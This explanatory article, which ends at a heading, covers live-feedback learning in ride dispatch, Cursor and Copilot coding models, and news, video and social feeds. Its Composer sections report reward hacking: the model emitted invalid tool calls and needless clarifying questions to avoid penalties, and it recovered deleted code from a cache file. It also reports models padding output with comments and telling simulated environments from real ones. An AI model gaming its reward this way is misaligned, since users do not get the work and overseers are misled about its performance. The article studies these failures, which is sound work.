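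According to Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023), the team had tested and revised the algorithm for more than a year before reaching a version that beat the old one on all the important measures. When a team picks the best of many versions, some of that version's measured advantage is often luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result here, because the test ran for a month in every region, but the lasting gains could be somewhat smaller than reported.

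During the control periods, Lyft ran its existing matching algorithm, which did not use the learned driver values. Lyft did not test a frozen copy of those values, so the experiment is evidence for using them but does not show how much of the gain came from updating them continually.

### Slower updates at DiDi and Uber

Earlier ride-hailing systems, including one at DiDi, learned driver values from past trips and kept them fixed for about a week. Because time was one of the model's inputs, the values could still differ between Monday morning and Friday night, but they could not reflect an unexpected change such as a bridge closure.

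DiDi departed from this approach in the online system that Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues built, which proposes matches every two seconds. The system became the main dispatch method in one large city outside China in late December 2021, around the time of Lyft's launch. It keeps one value per location in a table, partly because the earlier neural network was hard to run at the rate DiDi needed.

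Before that launch, a limited version ran for two weeks in five cities, alternating every three hours with a standard algorithm that ignored later earnings. Drivers' total income rose by 1.3% on average, weighted by the number of calls. The largest gain in any city was 2.0%, but income fell by 0.7% in one of the two smallest cities. The share of requests that ended in a completed ride fell in both of those cities. The team suspects that drivers and riders there are so few and spread out that simple matching already works well.

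They also compared the online system with an improved version of the older neural network, trained on past trips and held fixed. In a simulation built from three days of real data, the online system raised income more in two of three cities, while the fixed network did better in the third, where riders cancelled most often. The online values started from zero, and the team thinks too little experience early in the day led to matches that riders later cancelled. To limit this problem, they tuned the system to rely more on the fare early in the day and more on the learned values later. In one city, the weight on the fare fell from 0.43 in the morning to almost zero at night.

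Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* explains that online reinforcement learning is difficult because matching decisions affect how people move around in the real world, which makes the algorithm's stability the priority. Uber instead retrains a neural network every week on completed trips and on periods when drivers had no passenger. The matching algorithm then uses the network's values to favour trips that end where drivers are likely to find work.

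Weekly retraining gives Uber time to compare the values with what drivers later earned. Uber also monitors the network in use, and if its predictions get worse, the matching system automatically relies on them less. In switchback experiments, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%. The system now runs in more than 400 cities. Uber's engineers are also exploring real-time temporal-difference updates, so their caution seems to reflect what they can run safely now rather than an objection to online learning in principle.

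These percentages give a sense of scale, but they do not rank the companies, which tested different changes against different existing systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* puts the reliably measured gains in ride dispatch at around one percent, because the companies' existing matching algorithms were already strong. A gain of that size is worth a lot of money across millions of trips, but a badly designed experiment could miss it or show one that doesn't exist.

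### Newer systems at DiDi

DiDi's two most recent published systems learn more directly from completed rides, and both learn mostly offline. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes one that now operates in Brazil. The system decides whether to offer a rider's request to a particular driver at once or hold it for up to 30 seconds in case a better match appears.

In one version of its reward, a completed trip adds 1 point. A passenger's cancellation subtracts 0.6 points before a driver accepts and 1.2 points afterwards, when the driver may already be on the way. A driver's cancellation subtracts 0.8 points. The developers train the policy on past records and in a simulator, where it can explore without making real passengers wait. They recalculate the holding times each week from the previous seven days of data.

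In a three-week test in five Brazilian cities, which ended in January 2026, EXHOLD raised trip completion by 0.49% and driver income by 0.50% over DiDi's previous rules. Besides the basic points, its full reward gives less credit for a completed trip that the policy had held back and includes a small adjustment for waiting time. When the developers removed both adjustments and left only the basic points, completion was 1.76% lower than under the previous rules. DiDi recorded the same kinds of outcomes in both cases, so an accurate record of completions was not enough by itself to produce a better policy.

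*GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the other system in three cities. This system builds the whole set of matches with one neural network. The network learns to reproduce pairs that ended in completed trips, which is closer to supervised learning than to Lyft's method. DiDi does not know what would have happened with pairs it never offered to a driver. The network can still choose such a pair if it resembles ones that led to completed trips, but this relies on similar pairs having similar outcomes. Over 14 days, completion was 3.86% higher than with DiDi's existing system.

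Both experiments switched algorithms much more often than Lyft's did, every 30 minutes for EXHOLD and every hour for GenMatch. This may be reasonable, because holding back a poor match can prevent a cancellation within minutes, whereas moving drivers around a city takes hours. But drivers' locations carry over from one period to the next. If a policy leaves drivers in worse places, some of the harm occurs during the other policy's period, so a test with short periods can make the policy look better than it is.

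When Liu and colleagues also replayed past orders to compare GenMatch with older methods, DiDi's online method from 2022 completed about 0.5% to 0.7% fewer trips than the company's current system. In the 2022 simulation, the same method had completed more trips than its baseline in all three cities, but that baseline only minimised pickup distance. A live test might have favoured the online method more, since the later benefits of moving drivers are hard to simulate. Still, the comparison shows how much a method's reported gain depends on its baseline.

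## How does an agent learn from accepted code suggestions?

Much of what Cursor wants its Tab model to learn is when to show nothing. A ride-matching system doesn't have that option, because it has to deal with every request, even if only by making the rider wait. Jain points out that wrong suggestions distract programmers, and that sometimes even a perfect model could not know what the programmer will do next, in which case it is best to show nothing.

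### A price for interruptions

Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion has a higher expected reward than showing nothing exactly when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance.

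The same method works for any threshold t. With a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, the average is

(1 − t)p − t(1 − p) = p − t,

so the model earns most if it shows a suggestion only when p is greater than t. Only the ratio between the two rewards matters here. Rewards of 3 and −1 would also give a threshold of 25%.

With that threshold, one acceptance makes up for three rejections. Programmers accept or reject the suggestions, but Cursor chose that ratio, and whether it is right can't be judged from a record of acceptances. A programmer who loses their train of thought at every interruption might prefer a threshold of 60%.

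The simplified reward also does not account for how useful a suggestion is. A one-word completion with a 90% chance of acceptance would earn 0.65 on average, while a ten-line function with a 50% chance would earn 0.25, although the function saves far more typing. Jain says the reward in actual use depends on the suggestion's size, but does not give the formula.

Cursor could have kept its old model and added a filter. According to Jain, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, used such a filter. A small statistical model combined eleven features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor's team guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

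A filter can only remove suggestions, while retraining the Tab model can also change which suggestions it produces. Cursor preferred to retrain the model, partly because it already contains a detailed representation of the code, which a filter with eleven features lacks.

### The policy gradient

Cursor retrains the model with a policy gradient method. Let θ stand for the model's weights, s for the state of the code and a for the action. The policy π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s, R(s, a) is the reward, and J(θ) is the average reward. The policy gradient theorem states that

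∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)],

where ∇, the gradient, is the direction in which to adjust the weights to increase a quantity fastest, and E is the average over the situations that arise and the actions the model takes in them.

For each recorded action that the model chose, the algorithm works out which adjustment to the weights would make that action more likely. It multiplies this adjustment by the reward, so an acceptance makes the action more likely and a rejection makes it less likely. Then it averages the results over all the recorded actions. Because the model tries some actions more often than others, the formula uses a logarithm, which in effect divides each adjustment by the action's probability so that an action gets no extra credit just for being common.

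Cursor has no formula for how programmers react to code and doesn't need one, because the right-hand side uses only their reactions to suggestions the model has already shown.

Suppose the model shows a particular suggestion half the time in a certain situation, and programmers accept it 40% of the time. In twenty such situations, the model shows it ten times, for four acceptances and six rejections. The acceptances push towards showing it with a total strength of 4 × 0.75 = 3, and the rejections push the other way with 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the model will show it more often. With only one acceptance in ten, the pushes would be 0.75 and 2.25, and the model would show it less often. The algorithm never calculates the chance of acceptance, but Jain presumes that the model develops some internal estimate of it, or at least of whether it exceeds 25%.

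The ten occasions when the model showed nothing have a reward of zero and contribute nothing to the update. This makes it harder to correct a model that almost never shows a good suggestion, because it gets hardly any acceptances to learn from, than one that shows a bad suggestion too often and quickly accumulates rejections. The method therefore depends on exploration, though Jain does not say how much Cursor allows.

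The agent needs on-policy data because the formula averages over actions chosen by the current policy. If an update raises the probability of showing the suggestion from 50% to 80%, the old records contain it too rarely, and they may contain nothing about a reworded suggestion that the new model is more likely to show. Old data can be reweighted, but the methods for doing so become unreliable as the two policies become less similar. Jackson and colleagues add that training on another policy's data makes updates more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

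Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so 25 to 33 million arrive in each cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, although the model shows nothing for many of them. Cursor can run at most about 16 cycles a day, but each training step is based on far more evidence than one of Lyft's updates.

### Fewer interruptions, about as many acceptances

Cursor reported that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher accept rate. With the same amount of use, programmers therefore accept only about 1% more suggestions than before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01.

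The table shows what this would mean if programmers had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions. Cursor did not publish the real rate, so the 30% is only for illustration.

| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Not accepted | 700 | 487 |
| Total reward in Jain's simplified version | 50 | 106 |

Programmers get about the same number of useful suggestions and 213 fewer unwanted ones. That is a real improvement if interruptions are as bad for programmers as Cursor assumes. But the reward more than doubles while acceptances hardly change, and nearly all of the increase comes from the −0.25 that Cursor assigned to each rejection.

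The new model probably makes suggestions that programmers are more willing to accept, as well as making fewer of them, assuming that Cursor compared similar users doing similar work. If a perfect filter had removed 21% of the old model's suggestions, all of which programmers would have rejected, the accept rate would have risen by about 27% (1/0.79 ≈ 1.27). The reported increase is slightly larger, at 28%, and a real filter would have achieved less than a perfect one because it would also have removed some suggestions that programmers wanted.

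Users may be more willing to accept suggestions because the suggestions are better, or because they are shorter and safer. Jain does not report the average length of an accepted suggestion or how much of the accepted code users kept. The announcement also omits the number of users, the margin of error, and how Cursor made the comparison. Because Cursor compared the new model with its predecessor, the result does not show how much worse the new model would perform if the company froze it now.

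### From accepted to retained code

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It came to think that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and programmers told it that the results did not match what they needed.

GitHub therefore added other measures, including the number of characters that programmers accept and then retain. Unlike the acceptance rate, this measure gives more credit for longer suggestions and none for text that the programmer later deletes. For example, programmers might accept a closing bracket 95% of the time and a 200-character function 40% of the time, usually keeping 150 of the function's characters. The bracket has the higher acceptance rate, but the function averages 60 retained characters per suggestion, compared with less than 1 for the bracket.

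Counting characters has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise the count by writing more than needed. GitHub reports that an early version of its reinforcement learning favoured longer completions too strongly, and the model added too many comments. Comments are an easy way to add length because they can't break the program. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments.

GitHub reports 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate with its newer model. The delay before a suggestion also fell by 35%, so some of the gain may come from speed alone. A suggestion that appears sooner is more likely to arrive before the programmer has typed the same thing.

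GitHub uses the signal differently from Cursor. During training, it rewards the model for code that is valid, relevant and helpful. It then uses live acceptance and retention in A/B tests to decide whether to release the trained model. A company can therefore measure a deployment without feeding the measurements directly back into the policy. This approach is slower, but a flaw in the live measure can affect only the choice between finished models.

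### Composer's five-hour loop

Tab predicts one edit at a time, while Composer takes a request in ordinary language and works through many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, which can be very realistic because the real environment is also largely a computer. Jackson and colleagues say the hardest part to simulate is the person who gives the instructions and reacts to the results. They introduced training on real use to learn from that person directly.

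Each five-hour cycle begins with billions of tokens (the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes) from people's work with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns their reactions, most of which arrive within an hour of an edit, into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. Each new checkpoint has to pass tests that include CursorBench, whose tasks come from real work by Cursor's engineers (Naman Jain, 2026, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*). Shomil Jain, of the Tab announcement, is a different person.

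Jackson and colleagues say this reward is noisy even with on-policy data, and that they need large batches to see progress. This is plausible, since a programmer may be annoyed because the request was unclear, or may delete good code because the plan has changed.

In March 2026 they published three results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
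| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (delay) | −10.3% |

An A/B test is more suitable here than it was at Lyft, because most programmers do not compete for anything the model allocates. But the figures come from the company that sells the product, and it gave no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. For example, if 10% of users had sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, a relative fall of 3.13% would lower that to about 9.7%, or about three fewer complaints per thousand users. Such a small change could matter at Cursor's scale, but without a margin of error it is hard to rule out chance.

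The published results also omit how long an edit had to survive to count. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two similar measures that Cursor uses to test the software around its models. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether the user was satisfied. The user was probably satisfied if they move on to the next feature, and probably dissatisfied if they paste in an error message.

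Both measures can overstate or understate the quality of the agent's work, since a user may move on without noticing a bug or paste in an unrelated error. If Cursor also trains Composer on signals like these, the A/B test shows that the model got better at earning its reward, which is weaker evidence that programmers are better off.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Jackson and colleagues disclosed two cases of reward hacking, where a model raises its reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In both cases, Composer avoided a penalty by not doing the work.

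Composer uses tools by writing calls in a fixed format, and some of these calls are invalid. Cursor originally dropped examples with invalid calls from the training data, so those examples could not earn the negative reward that a failed attempt at a task could. As a result, Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

For example, suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task one time in five. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average. Cursor dropped the examples with broken calls, so they had no effect on the update, which amounts to a reward of 0. The algorithm lowers the probability of genuine attempts, and because probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of a broken call can rise even though broken calls never earn a positive reward. Cursor fixed the error by keeping these examples and giving them a negative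 reward.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The reward never made asking another question worse than making the edit, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring. Penalising every question would have been a mistake, because Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it changed the reward until the share stabilised. It has not published the new formula.

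Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works as intended because a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. But if a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug and gets a broken call or a needless question, the bug is still there. The harm from inaction therefore depends on the product, and designers have to include it in the reward. Jackson and colleagues regard each attempted hack as a bug report on the training system, since they think cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulator.

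### Composer after March 2026

Cursor has said little about this kind of learning in its later announcements. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published in the same month as the results above, describes reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. The reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice. The team added rewards when it noticed unwanted habits, such as long reasoning in code comments. The report does not describe live user feedback as a training signal.

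Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, also concentrates on simulated work, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. It addresses a weakness of evaluative feedback on long tasks, where a single reward for a session of hundreds of thousands of tokens gives very little information about which step was the mistake. Cursor inserts a hint at the point where the model went wrong, such as a list of available tools, and then trains the model to act without the hint as it would have with it. This is closer to instructive feedback, because the hint contains information about what a better action would look like.

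The simulated tasks also allowed reward hacking. In some of them, Cursor removed a feature from a codebase and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model worked out part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Moving training away from live users does not eliminate reward hacking, although a hack in a simulator has no immediate effect on anyone's work.

Cursor has since begun to build models with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had acquired Cursor by July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how programmers and agents work. The model can learn from this data without a reward, as language models do from other text. The reinforcement learning used specially constructed problems, each with a specified way to check the solution. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*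 describes a longer run of the same general kind, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Neither announcement mentions a live reward.

Cursor may still be learning from live feedback, since its announcements mostly explain how it prepared each model for release, and the five-hour loop begins after release. But the only published results for that loop are the three figures for Composer 1.5. The larger improvements Cursor reports come from big training runs between versions. For example, Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5. CursorBench does not measure persistent edits or complaints, so these scores cannot be compared directly with the live results. Still, they suggest that live learning supplements Cursor's periodic retraining rather than replacing it.

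There is still a case for keeping the live loop, because feedback from real sessions avoids a problem with simulation. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in it. But real feedback may become scarcer. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours in the background, with users returning only occasionally to judge finished work. Each judgement would be more informative about whether the user got what they wanted, because it would cover a complete result, but Cursor would have fewer judgements to learn from and would wait longer for each one.

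## How does an agent learn from engagement?

A feed collects far more feedback than a coding agent does. Each time someone opens a news page or a video app, the service picks a few items from a large stock and records what the person clicks, how long they watch and whether they come back. Companies call this behaviour engagement, and the service uses its records of it to adjust its next choices.

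Some feeds use reinforcement learning explicitly, while others use supervised learning to predict what each user will click or watch, and rank items by those predictions. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that a company that acts on its predictions and retrains on the results has built a feedback loop with an objective, whatever its engineers call the method. The choice of objective matters because a feed that promotes posts likely to get many likes will look very different from one that promotes posts likely to get long comments.

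### Choosing a story for Yahoo's front page

An early and influential version of the loop comes from Yahoo, whose front page highlighted one story at a time from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats choosing the story as a contextual bandit problem. The situation is the visitor, the action is the story, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

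Their algorithm, LinUCB, gives each story a the score

x·θₐ + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

and shows the story with the highest one. The list of numbers x describes the visitor, here mostly by how closely they resemble each of five groups of readers. The weights θₐ turn that description into an estimated chance of a click on story a. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix Aₐ summarises the visitors who have already seen the story, so the bonus is large for a new story, or for a kind of visitor who has rarely seen it, and α sets how much the bonus counts.

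The formula is simpler if the algorithm has no information about its visitors. The estimate is then the number of clicks divided by n + 1, where n is the number of times the story has appeared, and the bonus is α/√(n + 1). The bonus favors stories that have appeared less often, and it shrinks as the algorithm gathers data on them. With α = 0.2, an established story with 500 clicks from 9,999 appearances scores 0.05 + 0.002 = 0.052. A new one with 4 clicks from 99 appearances scores 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, so the next visitor sees the new one. If the new story still gets clicks at the same rate after 2,499 appearances, its score will have dropped to 0.04 + 0.004 = 0.044, and the next visitor will see the established story instead.

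Yahoo could also confine exploration, and the weaker stories it sometimes shows, to a small share of visits. In the design Li and colleagues describe, the algorithm experiments on these visits, called the learning bucket, while everyone else gets the story with the highest estimated click rate at that moment. The estimates keep changing as clicks come in, so this is a fairly pure form of continual learning. It suits news because a model frozen in the morning would have no click data on that afternoon's stories.

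### Replaying the log

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on logged visits instead of live visitors. The log came from May 2009, when Yahoo showed randomly chosen stories to a random share of visitors. The test goes through the log one visit at a time, and the algorithm picks a story for each visit. If its pick matches the story that the visitor actually saw, the algorithm learns from the recorded click or non-click. Otherwise the test discards the visit.

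Because Yahoo chose the stories at random, the visits the method keeps are a fair sample of what the algorithm would have met in real use. The method can therefore test an agent while it learns, which an ordinary test on old data can't do. But with 20 stories in the pool, it would keep only one visit in 20, or about 1.8 million of the 36 million in the week-long test. It also assumes that visits are independent, so it would miss any effect of today's story on what the same reader clicks tomorrow.

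With all the data, LinUCB's estimates produced 12.5% more clicks in the main bucket than a simple algorithm that explored at random and used no information about visitors. Most of this gain came from personalisation. Random exploration with the same visitor information as LinUCB was already 10.8% better than the simple algorithm, so the uncertainty bonus added only about 1.5%. The bonus mattered more when the algorithms could learn from just 1% of the visits. The best version of LinUCB then got about 10% more clicks than random exploration with the same information.

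Li and colleagues also made a smaller comparison that bears directly on freezing. On a single day's data, they tested algorithms whose knowledge of users' tastes came from a model trained eight months earlier, in September 2008. These algorithms beat the best ranking that ignored the visitor, but their performance was less stable than that of algorithms that learned users' tastes as they went.

### Learning from an older policy at YouTube

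YouTube can't easily use Yahoo's approach, because picking at random from millions of videos would produce some very poor recommendations. It also can't update its policy after each click. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender that learns by policy gradient, like Cursor's Tab, but from logs collected over several hours. Engineers call this off-policy learning, because the data comes from older versions of the policy and from entirely different recommenders.

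YouTube's reward adds up several kinds of user activity over the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation. A recommendation that the user ignores earns zero, so the policy loses only the space that a bad recommendation took up. Tab, by contrast, receives a reward of −0.25 when the user rejects a suggestion.

In old logs, a video can collect a lot of reward just because the old policy showed it often. Suppose video A earns a reward of 1 each time it appears and video B earns 2, but the old policy showed A 90% of the time. If we compute the policy gradient as if the new policy had produced these logs, the new policy ends up showing each video in proportion to its reward times its old frequency. That is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, so the new policy shows the worse video 82% of the time.

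The remedy is to multiply each record by

π(a | s) / β(a | s),

where π is the policy that the algorithm is updating and β is the policy that produced the record. Say the new policy currently shows each video half the time. Each record of A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each record of B gets a weight of 5. Out of 100 records, the 90 for A contribute 90 × 1 × 0.56 = 50 and the 10 for B contribute 10 × 2 × 5 = 100. Fresh data from the new policy would have given the same totals.

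In practice the correction is only approximate. YouTube didn't record β, and some of the other recommenders were outside the team's control, so the model has to estimate β from the choices in the log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares β to a propensity, statisticians' term for the chance that a patient with a given history receives a treatment. As with propensities in general, the correction can fail if the log lacks information that another recommender used to pick a video. The reweighted data can then make the video appear to have caused an interest that the viewer already had.

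The weights can also become very large. A video with a 1 in 10,000 chance under the old policy and a 1 in 10 chance under the new one would get a weight of 1,000, so a single chance click could dominate the update. Chen and colleagues cap the weights at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. Weighting cannot correct for videos that the old policy never showed, because there are no recorded responses to weight, so YouTube still needs some exploration. It explores by filling part of each page with videos drawn at random from those the policy already rates highly.

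### A page of recommendations

YouTube shows a page of videos rather than one, which calls for a second correction. The ordinary policy gradient keeps raising the probability of the best video until it approaches 1, even though a user who is going to see sixteen videos gains nothing from that. If the recommender draws K videos independently with replacement, a video with probability π appears on the page with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Chen and colleagues use the policy gradient for this quantity instead, which multiplies each update by

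K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹.

When K is 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video that the policy almost never picks. It falls to about 3.3 at π = 0.1 and about 0.08 at π = 0.3, when the video is almost certain to be on the page. The algorithm therefore stops promoting a video once it is likely to appear, which leaves room for the second- and third-best videos.

Chen and colleagues tested each change on live users for several days, while the models kept training on data less than 24 hours old.

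| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploratory data | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Reweighting old records | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Correcting for a page of videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

We can't add these figures together, because each experiment started from a system that already included the previous change. The reweighting worked as intended, since the share of recommendations from outside the old model's favourites nearly tripled. Whether users benefited is less clear. Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. In the next test, people viewed slightly fewer videos for longer, and Chen and colleagues took that as an improvement too. Either interpretation may be right, but we can't tell from the engagement figures.

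The system is a continual learner by the standard used for Tab. But as at Lyft and Cursor, the experiments did not compare it with a frozen copy, because both arms kept learning.

### Whole sessions, learned offline

To keep the noise down, Chen and colleagues weight each record only by its own recommendation, and ignore that a different policy would have led users into different situations. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) instead multiplies the weights for several successive recommendations. This better reflects what would have happened during a visit, but the noise grows quickly. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the combined weight is about 58, and if it is half as likely, the weight is about 0.001.

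Subtracting a constant from every reward before weighting, and adding it back afterwards, can reduce this noise. Suppose every recommendation in a log earned exactly 1, but the weights average 1.3 instead of the 1 that theory predicts. The plain estimate of the new policy's reward is then 1.3, when it should be 1. With a constant of 1, every adjusted reward is zero, so the weighted average is also zero, and adding the constant back gives the correct estimate of 1. The thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the constant that reduces the noise the most.

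The agent in the 2026 system uses offline learning. It trains only on trajectories that another policy collected, without access to the live service. If the operator repeats this training on newer logs, it becomes periodic retraining. According to the thesis, practitioners like the off-policy approach because they can train and evaluate a model without putting it in front of users.

### From clicks to surveys

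Yahoo's algorithm received a reward for each click. A click shows only that a headline was tempting. The reward was the same whether the reader found nothing in the story and left after three seconds or read to the end. Watch time, which is part of YouTube's reward, separates those two cases, but it can't distinguish someone who enjoyed an hour of videos from someone who watched for an hour when they meant to go to bed.

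Later feeds combine many signals. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that TikTok reportedly predicted viewing time, likes and comments in 2021. By April 2023 Twitter was predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Platforms also ask people directly, through questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" or a button for seeing less of something. Few people answer, so companies train a second model to predict how everyone else would answer, and use those predictions in the ranking. The feed then learns partly from predicted satisfaction, much as DiDi's dispatch system learned from predictions of completed rides. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many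 companies do this and that it can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back.

Retention is probably closer to what a company wants than any single click, and platforms use it to choose between ranking algorithms in A/B tests. But it takes a long time to measure, and one person's return next month is weak evidence of which of several hundred posts brought them back. Even with these additions, engagement still dominates the rankings, according to Milli and colleagues.

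### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested how well engagement matched what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 adult Twitter users in the United States who used the service at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This second set was the baseline because it reflected whom people chose to follow, without any ranking.

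Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which set each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the slant, any hostility towards the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

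The table gives the main differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings normally vary from tweet to tweet. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Rating | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
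| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Across all topics, people said they liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the most recent tweets, but for political tweets they liked its choices less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service. An agent with engagement as its reward would therefore have been rewarded for showing people political tweets they liked less.

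Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. The reduction came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So asking people what they want also introduces a bias. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal without the same loss of tweets from the other side. The researchers could choose only from these twenty or so tweets, half of them already selected for engagement, and a real platform could find better ones.

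The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one, which is not how people normally read them. A more important limit is that the audit compared two ways of ordering tweets at one moment, rather than a ranking model that kept learning and a frozen copy, so it can't show whether continued learning made the feed angrier. A frozen model that predicted engagement well might have picked much the same tweets. To find out, Twitter would have had to run both versions for months and survey the users of each.

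### Replies and disagreement

A newer audit suggests how learning could make things worse. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as caring, tradition or security, and compared these with the values each user said they held.

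People followed accounts that broadly shared their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to express values that users ranked lower (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) and slight for Republicans (−0.04), whose correlation was slightly positive in a replication.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may be the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to things that didn't, and Democrats did so more. Twitter's published documentation gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. In a simplified score with only these two signals, a post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply gets 5 + 27 = 32 points. A post with a 20% chance of a like and no chance of a reply gets 20, so it ranks lower, even if the replies to the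 first post come from annoyed readers.

If the algorithm learns from those replies, it will show more posts that provoke them and receive more replies. Epstein and colleagues say that this loop fits their findings but that nobody has yet tested it as a cause. The evidence about replies is also thin, because they had 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people, and only about 65 were replies if replies made up the reported 6.8%. The loop wouldn't need continual learning either, since a frozen model that takes a user's recent replies as an input could also produce it.

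### Why companies still use it

Engagement is useful as a reward because it is easy to collect and arrives within seconds or minutes. Yahoo's pool of stories changed every hour, so a survey returned a week later would have come too late to help choose between that day's stories. Chen and colleagues note that users see only a small fraction of YouTube's videos and give explicit feedback on an even smaller fraction. An agent that waited for ratings would learn nothing about most of what it could recommend.

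Engagement also records what people do, which economists often trust more than what people say. Someone may tell a researcher they want more foreign news because that seems like the right answer, and then never read any. In the X audit, likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, so the problem may be the weight given to particular kinds of engagement more than engagement in general.

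A company could act on that and still use engagement as a signal, by giving replies less weight or adding predictions of survey answers. This may reduce engagement less than companies fear. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much those people liked and shared posts.

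## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' approval?

Unlike a feed, which can only rank posts that other people have written, a chatbot writes each answer for the person who asked. If its reward is approval, it can learn to write whatever that person will approve of. In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew that version within days.

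### An update that did well in tests

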